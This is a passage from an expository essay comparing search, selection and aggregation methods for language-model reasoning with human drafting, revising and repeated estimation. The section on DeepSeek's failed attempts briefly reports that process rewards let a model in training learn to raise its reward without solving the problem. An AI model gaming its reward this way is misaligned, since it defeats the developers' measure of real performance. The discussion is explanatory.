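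The program can instead have the model finish the partial chain several times and count the successes. These continuations, called rollouts, directly measure what the model can do from that point. But they use a lot of computation, and the program needs some way to recognise a success. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that run code against tests or fall back on a majority vote. A few rollouts can also miss a workable chain. If the model would succeed from some point 10 percent of the time, four rollouts would all fail in 66 percent of cases, and 16 would in 19 percent.

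### When early scores mislead

Even with a good scorer, a beam search can discard every workable chain at any step, and the risk accumulates over many steps. If the search has a 95 percent chance of keeping at least one workable chain at each step, and the errors are independent, it will still have one after ten steps only about 60 percent of the time.

Yu and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance, using two models with 7 billion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if any finished chain was right. On the GSM8K word problems, search with a process reward model was more than 20 points ahead of independent sampling when each produced one finished chain. When each produced 32, search was about 5 points behind on GSM8K and nearly 30 points behind on the harder MATH problems. In searches guided by an outcome value model, between 77 and 89 percent of the failures happened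 because the scorer ranked every workable chain too low at some step.

This measure, coverage, favours independent sampling because it leaves out the final selection. But the search fell behind even though it used more computation, generating eight candidates for each one it kept. It also did worst on the hardest problems, where search should be most useful. With one of the two models, the process reward model's deficit was 12 points on the easiest MATH problems and 38 on the hardest.

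A wrong judgement can also exclude an answer that the model has already found. Yao and colleagues found that their crossword program pruned correct solutions because GPT-4 didn't recognise rare or obsolete words. For example, it judged "agend", an old form of "agendum", to be a misspelling.

Monte Carlo tree search can return to a neglected branch, but early scores still affect how often it does. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, ran an AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K with Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023. Accuracy fell from 56.7 to 53.6 percent when the budget rose from 6,000–8,000 tokens to 16,000–18,000. Best-of-n with 32 candidates reached 53.4 percent using 3,500 tokens. The failed searches had spent most of their visits on a few branches they had favoured early.

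Their remedy was mainly a different rule for dividing the visits. With eight candidate steps and 24 visits, the program gives each candidate one visit, drops the worse half, gives the remaining four two visits each, and so on. This rule and some added randomness raised accuracy at the larger budget to 58.4 percent, with the same network and scorer.

In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that fail in opposite ways. One, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, needs many visits before its averages are informative. With 3,000 tokens per problem and an 8-billion-parameter model, it reached an answer on only 26 percent of the MATH-500 problems. The other saves tokens by merging steps with a similarity score above 0.75, but it permanently discards the unexplored branches of the step it merges away. With a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, it ran out of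 branches on 1,308 of 1,319 problems, and its average use stayed near 2,000 tokens whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000.

### DeepSeek's failed attempts

DeepSeek tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search while developing its reasoning model R1, but neither succeeded, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper gives three reasons for the failure of process rewards: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, and to stop the model in training from learning to raise its reward without solving the problem. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) also reports trying many ways of rewarding single steps and finding none that worked. Even the plausible ones suited only one kind of task.

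DeepSeek tried to repeat AlphaGo's success with tree search. A scorer would guide each step of the search, the company would train the model and the scorer on the good answers it found, and the improved pair would search better. But a language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at every point, whereas a chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the program could extend each node, which could leave the search stuck on a mediocre solution. DeepSeek also found it too difficult to train a scorer accurate enough for the cycle to keep improving.

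This is stronger evidence against using search to train a general reasoner than against using it to answer questions. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that tree search can improve answers when a trained scorer is already available, and that process reward models can help rank answers or guide a search. DeepSeek instead rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, an early version's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and the model began to explore alternatives within a single chain.

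### Proofs that a computer can check

Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best where a program can reliably check results, as in mathematics and programming. Studies in those fields often report gains of 10 to 40 percent over a single run that always takes the most probable token, while the gains for open-ended writing are usually marginal. Formal proof suits search especially well, because a proof checker can test each step as well as the finished proof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that combines Monte Carlo tree search with a model trained to find proofs. Aristotle performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

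AlphaProof Nexus, from Google DeepMind, applies search to research problems. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean also accepts unfinished proofs, in which the word "sorry" marks a gap. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports running the full system on 353 open problems from Paul Erdős's collection. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

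The system searches at two levels. It keeps a population of unfinished proofs and chooses which to develop with

$$\text{score} = q + 0.2\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i V_i}}{v + 1}$$

where $q$ is the proof's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, $v$ is the number of times the program has already chosen it, and $\sum_i V_i$ is the total for all the proofs under consideration. A Gemini model then works on the chosen proof and can send individual gaps to AlphaProof, an older prover that runs its own tree search, typically limited to 400 simulations per gap.

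On one Erdős problem, AlphaProof filled three of four gaps. The Gemini model judged the fourth too large and split it into smaller statements. On the next call, AlphaProof proved everything that remained.

Lean can check the steps a proof contains, but it can't determine whether a gap is routine or contains the whole difficulty. In many failed attempts, the system had moved the core of the problem into a single gap that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Another Gemini model judges which unfinished proofs are promising by ranking up to seven at a time. The system converts these rankings into ratings like those used for chess players, and uses the ratings to supply $q$. The choice of which proofs to pursue therefore depends on a fallible judgement, even with a perfect checker.

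Tree search contributed less to these results than the system's design suggests. Tsoukalas and colleagues later gave the nine solved problems to a much simpler agent, which wrote proofs, read Lean's error messages and tried again, without tree search or a shared population. This agent solved all nine, while AlphaProof's tree search on its own solved none. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems but about half as cost-efficient on most of the others. The comparison covered only problems the full system had already solved, so it doesn't show how many of the other 344 either design could solve with more attempts. But it does suggest that a capable model with reliable feedback needs less search.

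### Where pruning resembles weighing

Pruning in the Game of 24 does well on the test for basing. If the remaining numbers were 10, 13 and 1 instead of 10, 13 and 13, a competent scorer would keep the branch, because they add up to 24. The score depends on whether the remaining numbers can make 24, and it determines whether the model continues the branch. Pruning is closer to Dennett's picture of deliberation than best-of-n is, since his deliberators also decide which lines of thought to ignore while they are still thinking. People who plan several moves ahead do something similar.

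Weighing is harder to find, because the scorer usually reads one partial chain per run and the program then sorts the scores. The model also doesn't use what it works out on one branch when it works on another. Doing 13 − 9 = 4 and then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves the same two numbers as doing these steps in the opposite order, but a plain tree search scores the two results separately.

Some systems compare branches or share results between them. Yao and colleagues put several partial results into one prompt, so a single run could compare their merits. Among these methods, the clearest case of weighing is the rater in AlphaProof Nexus, which must explain its ranking by comparing the strategies and the remaining gaps. AlphaProof Nexus also stores every gap that AlphaProof has proved or disproved, so a result from one attempt is available to all the others. But the formula that chooses the next proof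 receives only the rating and the visit counts, not the rater's reasons.

The programmer's settings can matter as much as the scores. In the earlier example with steps A and B, changing $c$ from 1 to 0.2 gives A a score of 0.63 and B a score of 0.55, so the search doesn't return to B. A fixed rule doesn't by itself make the search someone else's, since people don't choose most of the habits that direct their attention either. But a person who runs out of ideas with plenty of time left can notice this and start again. The merging method that Mahila and colleagues tested stopped with most of its budget unused because its developers had fixed the threshold in advance.

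In an ordinary tree search, the model that writes the steps has no access to the full tree. Each time the program calls it, the prompt contains only the path from the question to the current node. If the program has just abandoned three other branches, the prompt doesn't include them, so the model continues as if this path were the first one tried.

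## Models that read and combine their own candidate solutions

A program can give the model what an ordinary tree search withholds by putting its other attempts into the prompt. In in-context aggregation, the outer loop collects several candidates, adds them to the question and calls the network again to write a new answer. If $x$ is the question and $r_1, \ldots, r_N$ are the candidate chains, the final answer is a draw from

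$$\hat{y} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_N)$$

A selector can only return one of the answers it receives, while a model that reads the candidates and then samples a new response can produce any text. Best-of-n makes an answer at most $n$ times as likely as in a single draw. That limit doesn't apply to a model that reads the candidates, because reading them changes the probabilities it samples from.

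In the example of Jones's two job offers, every selector returns Swarthmore because considerations G and H are in separate arguments. A model that reads both arguments has G and H in the same text. If it adds them up correctly, it will answer Chicago, which is neither argument's conclusion.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OPE*, write the overall probability of an answer $a$ as

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{R} \pi(a \mid x, R)\,P(R \mid x)$$

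where $R$ is a set of candidates. The result depends on which candidates the model writes and on how well it uses them. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on the use and neglected the writing. They drew 256 chains per question from a small model on problems from HMMT, a high-school mathematics competition. The chance that at least one chain was right kept rising, but the accuracy of a vote levelled off after about 20 chains, because so many chains made the same mistakes. A model that read them all would mostly be reading the same few errors. Their remedy is to have the model first list several different strategies in one text, and then write one chain for each.

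### Reading all the chains at the end

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HEAVYSKILL*, tested in-context aggregation on more than a dozen models. The program draws 8 or 16 independent chains, shortens them to fit the prompt, shuffles them so that their order doesn't matter, and presents them as the work of numbered "thinkers". The prompt tells the model to compare their reasoning, that the majority may be wrong, and that it may write a fresh solution only if every thinker has failed.

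GPT-5 generated 16 chains for each problem in BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. A single chain was right 70.1 percent of the time on average, and a vote among the 16 was right 73.0 percent. When GPT-5 read the chains and then wrote an answer, it was right 82.5 percent of the time. At least one chain was right on 91.0 percent of the problems, so reading closed about half the gap between the vote and an ideal selector, which would pick a correct chain whenever there was one.

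Having a model read and combine its own candidate solutions doesn't always beat voting. With eight chains on HMMT, Qwen3-32B scored 73.3 percent by voting and 60.8 percent by reading and combining. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat, the combined answers were no better than single ones.

The method can also solve problems that none of the chains solved. On HMMT, at least one of eight chains from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was right on 90.0 percent of the problems, while at least one of its four combined answers was right on 93.3 percent. Wang, Guo and colleagues report such gains in nearly half of their trials, but their tables show them for only a few pairs of model and test. Even in these cases, the model may have solved the problem from scratch instead of combining the chains.

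The program can also return the combined answers to the model for another round. Over four rounds, average accuracy rose, but the share of problems with at least one right answer fell. The answers apparently became more alike, which helps if they converge on the right answer but removes the alternatives if they converge on a wrong one.

### Sharing findings during the search

In HeavySkill, no chain can use another's discoveries until all of them have finished. In *Share More, Search Less*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the chains exchange findings while they are still running, a method they call collaborative parallel thinking. Each chain keeps its own full history. Every 2,048 tokens, the program pauses the chains and has the same model extract short notes from each, such as an intermediate result or a counterexample. The program drops notes that closely resemble earlier ones and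 adds the rest to a common pool. When sharing is on, every chain receives up to 512 notes from this pool.

The program starts sharing notes when the rate of new notes falls below 40 percent of its initial level, and stops when it falls below 10 percent. With these thresholds and 64 branches of a small Qwen model, the average branch was right 66.8 percent of the time on the 2025 HMMT problems. This fell to 63.4 percent when the program shared notes from the start, probably because the branches settled on similar approaches too soon, and to 59.7 percent when it waited until the rate fell below 30 percent.

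The model chooses what to write down, but the program identifies repeats by comparing numerical representations of the notes. If the pool holds more than 512 notes, the program picks among them at random. Nothing checks whether a note is true before it goes to all 64 branches, so a mistake can spread as easily as a discovery.

### What wrong attempts do to the reader

Failed attempts in the prompt can make a model worse at the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models questions that strong open models got right only some of the time. They put one or two wrong solutions in the prompt and told the model to check each before writing its own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a single wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9 to 17.5 percent. Stronger models resist the effect better. GPT-5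 and Gemini 3 Pro never lost more than about six points on the four sets of competition problems they attempted.

The new answers also resembled the wrong drafts. Cheng and colleagues measured this on the Game of 24 by treating each expression as a tree of numbers and operations and counting the fewest changes needed to turn one tree into another. For example, the wrong draft (10 − 4) + (13 − 9) is one change away from the solution (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Answers written after reading a wrong draft were closer to it than answers written without it. A correct answer can be close to a wrong draft, as in this example, but here the greater closeness came with much lower accuracy.

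Telling the model that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. Some models recovered when they identified the error themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly after correctly judging a draft to be wrong. This is a problem for basing, because the rejected draft still influences the answer without being a reason for it, much as the thought of having fun leads Boghossian's depressed man to think about suffering.

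Repeated revision can make the damage worse. When each of GPT-OSS-20B's answers became the draft for its next attempt, accuracy declined from round to round, while a vote over independent answers steadily improved. Two remedies helped:

- The model wrote a general strategy without access to the draft, then used it to filter out the draft's bad steps. On difficult science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B from 16.9 to 43.7 percent, close to the 47.0 percent it scored with no draft.
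- Cheng and colleagues trained the same model to start afresh after rejecting a draft. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 17.5 to 40.6 percent, but it then made less use of drafts that were right.

### Training on the candidates instead of reading them

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, keep the candidates out of the final prompt altogether. Their program uses them to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the network, and the model then answers from the question alone. Each training step changes the adapter's weights $\phi$ by

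$$\phi^{(s)} = \phi^{(s-1)} - \alpha\,\nabla_{\phi} L\big(\phi^{(s-1)}\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $L$ is lower when the network gives the candidates' text a higher probability. By itself, this would teach the model to imitate the candidates, including their mistakes. The researchers therefore prepare the adapter's starting weights in advance, on thousands of other problems, so that the same steps lead to a correct solution.

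They tested the adapter method on ten sets of mathematics and science questions, with eight wrong candidates for each question. With it, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 41 percent, twice the score of the best method that put the candidates in the prompt but about five points below the same model working alone with a budget of 16,000 tokens. When up to three of the eight candidates were right, the adapter method scored about ten points above the model working alone.

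Adding wrong candidates also helped the adapter method more than it helped the methods that read the candidates in the prompt. In a test with a smaller model, going from 2 to 16 wrong candidates raised the adapter method's score from 15.2 to 26.5 percent, while the prompt methods never reached 7 percent.

### Weighing arguments or counting answers

A model that sees rival arguments in one prompt can weigh them against each other, for example by using a proof in one candidate to reject an assumption in another. But it could also ignore the arguments and pick the most common answer.

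Wu and colleagues devised a test to distinguish the two. They took questions on which four to seven of the eight candidates were right, and swapped the right and wrong final answers without changing the reasoning. For example, a chain might now calculate that nine eggs at two dollars each cost 18 dollars but give 20 as the answer. A model that followed the reasoning would detect the mismatch and mostly keep its answer. But accuracy fell by up to 52 points for a model that was simply prompted to combine the candidates, and by up to 64 points for one trained to do so with reinforcement learning, so both had relied heavily on counting answers.

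The models in that test were small. On BeyondAIME, GPT-5's combined answers were 9.5 percentage points more accurate than the vote. It could not have achieved this by counting alone, so it must have done some reasoning of its own about the candidates or the problem. In-context aggregation therefore gives a model the best opportunity for weighing and basing among the methods so far, but whether a model uses that opportunity has to be tested case by case.

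The adapter method lost only 5 to 17 points in the swap test, so its answers depend much more on the reasoning in the candidates. The candidates also affect one another, since training a separate adapter on each and voting over the eight results was 10.3 points less accurate than training one adapter on all of them. This is good evidence that the method bases its answers on the candidates' reasoning. It is harder to locate where it weighs the candidates against each other, because the final run never has the rival arguments in its text. The process is more like improving one's judgement by reading than comparing two arguments side by side.

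### The Navier–Stokes proof

The largest known example combines most of the methods discussed so far. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, its speed growing without limit in finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force.

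OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. On September 1, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They assigned all the open ones and some easier questions to agents running on an unreleased model. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Some groups received the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that require a proof that flows always stay smooth, and others received the versions that require a proof that flows can break down.

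One of the easier questions concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents from the others to it, and put the Euler solution in their prompts. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

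The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and received this kind of guidance. It found a proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released, took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

| Selection | Made by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which problems to attempt | People | Rumours and the new model's test results |
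| Which version each group received | People | A plan to cover every version |
| Which ideas to pursue within a group | Models | Messages, code results and stored web pages |
| Where to move agents | People | The Euler solution |
| Which insights to pass between groups | A model, at the researchers' request | Each group's intermediate results |
| Whether the formal proof is valid | Software (Lean) | Every step of the proof |
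| Whether the formal statement matches the prize problem | People | The meaning of both statements |

A human has to make the last check because Lean can verify a proof of the wrong statement, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. Human selection also began long before the run. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years building a breakdown from an infinite series of smooth layers, an approach that most specialists did not use. Their version needed a force that wasn't smooth. According to Quanta, OpenAI's system relied heavily on their work.

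So did Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, whose results on the Euler equations were the source of the rumours. They had used OpenAI's products for their drafts. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products improved its models.

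No single run could have weighed everything the agents produced. They sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly 48,000 per message, so most of what an agent tried probably never reached another agent. When an agent did read and answer another agent's argument, it could weigh that argument much as happens in HeavySkill. People, rather than agents, weighed the reason for concentrating on Navier–Stokes, which was that a solution to the related Euler problem made success more likely.

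### Second thoughts or testimony?

When a run reads a chain from another run of the same network, it isn't obvious whether it is reconsidering its own thought, like a person returning to yesterday's solution, or assessing someone else's, like a person reading a colleague's solution. HeavySkill's prompt attributes the chains to other thinkers, and the prompt in *Share More, Search Less* calls the shared notes "external information". Developers chose this wording, but it fits the run's situation, since the run has no memory of writing the candidates. The network also computes the same probabilities for the same prompt, whoever wrote the text in it.

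The model that combines the candidate solutions doesn't have to be the one that wrote them. Wang, Guo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct read chains from a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its combined answers were more accurate than the average chain, even though it is worse than the smaller model at solving such problems alone.

There is still some reason to call it reconsideration when the network is the same. If a mathematician finds an old proof in her own handwriting but doesn't remember writing it, she has to check it as carefully as a colleague's, yet we would still say she was going back over her own work. The same description fits a run that reads an earlier run's chain if the agent is the network, but not if the agent is the conversation, because then it had no earlier opinion to reconsider.

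The distinction matters less when the model checks the argument. Someone who follows a proof and finds it sound has a reason to believe the theorem regardless of who wrote the proof, while someone who accepts an answer because a source gave it is relying on testimony. The small models that failed the swap test were mostly accepting the candidates' answers without checking the arguments.

In collaborative parallel thinking, each branch's prompt contains all of its own earlier steps, so the branch can go back and correct them. The prompt also contains short notes on the other branches' findings, often without the reasoning behind them. The branch can use a noted result as it is or work it out again, but the second option uses up the time that sharing was meant to save.

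## Drafting, revising and second guesses in human thought

People also produce several versions of an answer and keep only one. Psychologists have studied this most closely in writers, who leave drafts behind, and in people who estimate the same number twice. Their work makes it possible to compare an outer loop with a person in some detail, starting with what each does with a rejected version.

### Planning, translating and reviewing

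In the 1970s many teachers treated writing as a series of stages, in which students first planned, then wrote, then rewrote. Linda Flower, who studied rhetoric, and the psychologist John R. Hayes proposed a different model in *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981). It has three main processes, and any of them can interrupt the others:

- In planning, the writer generates ideas, organises them and sets goals.
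- In translating, the writer turns ideas into sentences.
- In reviewing, the writer evaluates the text or the plan and revises it.

A fourth part, the monitor, determines when the writer moves from one process to another. The model also includes the writer's long-term memory and the "task environment", which covers the assignment, the audience and the text written so far. Each new sentence therefore changes the task environment for the next one.

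Writers' goals can also change as they draft. Flower and Hayes asked one writer to describe his or her own job for readers of *Seventeen*, a magazine for teenage girls. Suppose a nurse starts this task by listing her duties. After two paragraphs she notices that her best sentence is about the first night she worked alone. She decides that the article should be about fear, and cuts the list. The list was accurate and served her first goal well, but she now judges it by a goal she formed only after writing it.

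### Thinking aloud

Flower and Hayes based the model on recordings of people thinking aloud, saying whatever came to mind as they wrote. Researchers study the transcript, called a protocol, alongside the writer's notes and drafts. This reveals things that a finished text can't, such as a plan the writer dropped before writing any of it down.

A protocol is still incomplete. Hayes and Flower compared the analyst to someone tracking a porpoise, which surfaces only now and then. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report the thoughts they are attending to, but not steps so practised that they no longer notice them. Asking people to explain their thoughts, rather than just voice them, can also change how they think.

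Chains of thought have a similar weakness as evidence, since the reasons a model writes may not be what led to its answer. But a language model computes each new step from the chain it has already written, whereas a writer would go on thinking much as before if the recorder broke.

### Why Hayes removed the monitor

In the diagram of the model, the monitor looks like a master process that controls the rest, roughly like an outer loop. Hayes (2012), in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, explains that he and Flower meant it to represent a difference in habit between people who finish planning before they write and people who plan as they go. They did not mean it to control how the other processes did their work.

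Hayes's later model replaces the monitor with task schemas, a writer's stored ideas of how to do a job such as revising or summarising. A schema for revision might include the goal, the features of the text to check and the number of passes to make. Writers can change their schemas through experience or instruction. In an outer loop, the corresponding settings are lines of code, which the model that writes the candidates usually cannot change.

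Hayes also stopped treating planning and revision as separate processes. He still thinks writers do both, but he came to see each as an application of the whole writing process. Someone who writes an outline has to think of ideas, evaluate them, put them into words and write them down, just as they would for the article itself. Revision begins when the writer detects a problem in an existing text. The writer then plans a solution, puts it into words and replaces the old passage.

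On this view, a writer who revises uses what is wrong with the old passage to produce the new one, rather than only choosing between texts that already exist. Best-of-n also has a generator and an evaluator, but the evaluator's result never reaches the generator.

### How experienced writers revise

Several studies found that first-year university students mostly fix local problems, such as spelling and grammar, when asked to revise. Experienced writers also deal with global ones, such as the order of the argument. In one of these studies, from 1980, Nancy Sommers interviewed both groups. The students described revision mainly as changing words, while the experienced writers described it as finding the shape of their argument. Many of the experienced writers used a first draft to discover what they wanted to say.

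One explanation for why inexperienced writers revise poorly was that they can't coordinate finding a problem with fixing it. David Wallace and Hayes suspected that university students could do this but misunderstood the task. After eight minutes of instruction on what experienced writers do when they revise, the students' revisions improved dramatically. So, at least for these students, much of the difference from experienced writers lay in what they looked for.

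People also read differently depending on what they are looking for. Hayes points out that someone reading a text as source material tries to get the gist and pays little attention to grammar or ambiguity, while an editor has to notice both. A person can switch between these ways of reading on the same page. A reward model in a best-of-n loop applies the same learned standard to every candidate, and a developer who wants a different standard has to change the prompt or the network.

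Detecting a problem is also different from diagnosing it. In 1986 Flower, Hayes and three colleagues described writers who sense that a sentence is bad without knowing why. These writers can still rewrite the sentence by going back to what they meant and putting it in new words. A writer with a diagnosis, such as that the sentence has two possible subjects, can fix that fault and keep the rest. Drawing another candidate after a low score is like rewriting without a diagnosis, though the writer at least knows which sentence failed.

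### Two guesses from one person

The nearest human counterpart to self-consistency is what psychologists call the crowd within. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second, different guess at each question, immediately in one group and three weeks later in another. Neither group knew beforehand that the questions would be repeated. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone.

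Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with students at the University of Leuven. They registered their methods and analysis before collecting data, which prevents researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the best result. The effect appeared again in both conditions. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the right answer, with distances measured in percentage points.

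| Study and timing | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Typical distance between guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 19 points |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 23 points |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 16 points |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 19 points |

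In the replication, averaging the two guesses reduced the squared error of the first guess by 8 percent when the second guess was immediate and by 10 percent when it came three weeks later. Steegen and colleagues also report effect sizes, which divide the average improvement over the first guess by how much the improvement varies between people. The effect size was 0.40 for immediate guesses (95 percent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.49) and 0.34 after three weeks (0.17 to 0.51). If improvements follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.40 means that about two people in three do better by averaging.

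The second guesses were less accurate than the first in all four groups, which suggests that people hadn't looked up the answers in between. It also suggests that a worse guess can improve the average. Suppose someone guesses that 40 percent of airports are in the United States, and later guesses 20 percent. The right answer was 32.3 percent, so the second guess is further off than the first, but their average, 30 percent, is closer than either.

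### Why waiting can help

If the two guesses are $g_1$ and $g_2$, with errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the squared error of their average is

$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2} - \frac{(g_1-g_2)^2}{4}$$

The first term on the right is the mean of the two squared errors. The second term is never negative, so the squared error of the average guess can't exceed that mean, and it falls further below the mean the further apart the guesses are. The average can still be less accurate than the first guess alone if the second guess is much worse.

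Someone who has just answered a question still remembers the guess and the thoughts behind it, so a second guess tends to stay close to the first. After three weeks, they have forgotten much of this, and other facts may come to mind. In both studies, the typical distance between guesses (the last column of the table, calculated from the formula) was larger after the delay, which fits this explanation.

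The evidence that waiting increases the benefit is mixed. In the original study, the improvement over the first guess was significantly larger after three weeks, but the improvement over the second guess was not. Steegen and colleagues found the reverse in their replication. Their averages in the table show that the delayed second guesses were further from the first but also much less accurate, and these two effects seem to have cancelled out in the comparison with the first guess. The students in the delayed group were also more accurate from the start, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

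Even with a delay, a person's guesses share most of their errors. By the formula that Kohli applied to panels of AI judges, two guesses in the replication were worth about 1.1 independent guesses when the second was immediate and 1.2 when it came three weeks later. Vul and Pashler estimated that a second guess gives about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person if made immediately, and a third if made three weeks later. Separate runs of a language model don't need a delay. But neither method removes an error that all the guesses share. If a person's guesses scatter around 60 and the truth is 30, more guesses will only bring the average closer to 60.

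### Assuming the first guess is wrong

People can also contradict themselves on purpose. In 2009 Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked participants to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether these reasons made it too high or too low, and then estimate again. Ideally, the second estimate in this method, which they called dialectical bootstrapping, rests on different assumptions and errs in the opposite direction, so the errors partly cancel. Unlike waiting, the method uses the person's memory of the first guess, because the person has to challenge the reasons behind it.

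Herzog and Hertwig found that their method produced a larger gain than simply estimating again. Chris White and John Antonakis reanalysed the data with a different measure of accuracy and found no difference between the two groups. They noted that people who tried again without the instruction repeated their first estimate in about 20 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for those who followed it. Their measure removed the influence of these repetitions. In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) reply that people really are reluctant to change their minds, and that the method was meant to overcome this reluctance. They concede that its advantage depends on how one measures accuracy.

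One step of the instruction can do harm when used alone. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, had people estimate, for example, what percentage of survey respondents preferred politics to sports. Before the second guess, some participants had to state whether their first was too high or too low. In a laboratory study with 457 people, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first guess 55 percent of the time without this question and 49 percent of the time with it. In each of the first five studies, the question made people less likely to adjust in the right direction.

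Gaertig and Simmons explain the result by distinguishing two ways of making a second guess. Suppose Sally's guesses scatter around the right answer, 55 percent, and her first is 62. If she guesses again from the same range, the new guess will be lower about three times in four. If she instead starts from 62 and has no idea which way to move, she will go the wrong way half the time. In the laboratory study, participants who answered the question moved further from the middle of the scale 40 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the others. This was usually the wrong direction, because about three quarters of first guesses were already too extreme. The question helped when the right answer was itself extreme.

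Herzog and Hertwig's participants had to think of reasons their first guess might be wrong before considering whether it was too high or too low, while Gaertig and Simmons asked only whether it was too high or too low. The comparison is indirect, but it suggests that contradicting oneself helps when it brings new considerations to mind, and that choosing a direction without a reason can remove the benefit of guessing again.

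None of these studies shows that people deliberate by averaging. The participants made the guesses, but the researchers calculated the averages, so the experiment was a kind of outer loop. A person who knows about the effect can take the average deliberately, treating each guess as evidence. Herzog and Hertwig left open whether people do this without being told to.

### Searching and pruning

People also search through possible actions and abandon some before following them to the end. Bas van Opheusden, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues studied this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), using a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 36 squares. They fitted people's moves with a computer model that builds a tree of possible continuations, extends the most promising one, and prunes moves that look much worse than the best alternative. As players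 gained experience, the model predicted their moves best when it searched deeper and overlooked fewer features of the position. The researchers found the same pattern in data from more than a million people who played on their phones.

This evidence about the players' planning is indirect, because the researchers inferred the search from the moves. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot recorded chess players thinking aloud as they chose a move, and found that they often returned to a move they had already examined and explored it further. This resembles a tree search that goes back to a neglected branch. But a player may return to a move because of an idea that came up while examining a different one, whereas a typical tree search chooses branches with a formula that uses only scores, probabilities and counts.

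Human pruning isn't always sensible. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012), Quentin Huys and colleagues had people plan short sequences in which each move won or lost money. People tended to stop considering a sequence once it included a large loss, even when later gains would have outweighed it and the habit cost them money. Huys and colleagues regard the habit as a reflex, so a person's pruning can be as insensitive to the particular case as a fixed threshold in a program.

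Skilled people may not need to search much. In a 1995 study, Gary Klein and colleagues asked chess players to think aloud about unfamiliar positions, and the first move a player considered was usually a good one. In 2003, Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed handball players scenes from a game and asked what the player with the ball should do. The players' first options were better on average than their later ones, and those who generated more options tended to make worse final choices.

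In independent runs of a language model, the first answer is no more likely to be right than the tenth. But the order in which the handball players thought of their options was related to the options' quality, so some selection had apparently taken place before they compared them.

In Hayes's model of how children write, a child can stay on topic either by rejecting irrelevant statements after thinking of them, as a rejection sampler does, or by suppressing them before they come to mind. Hayes suggests that think-aloud studies could show how often children propose irrelevant statements. Older children more often write essays with subtopics, which Hayes models as a stack. The child adds a subtopic to the top of the stack, removes it when it is finished, and returns to the topic below, much as a depth-first search returns to an earlier node.

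### A person revising and a program selecting

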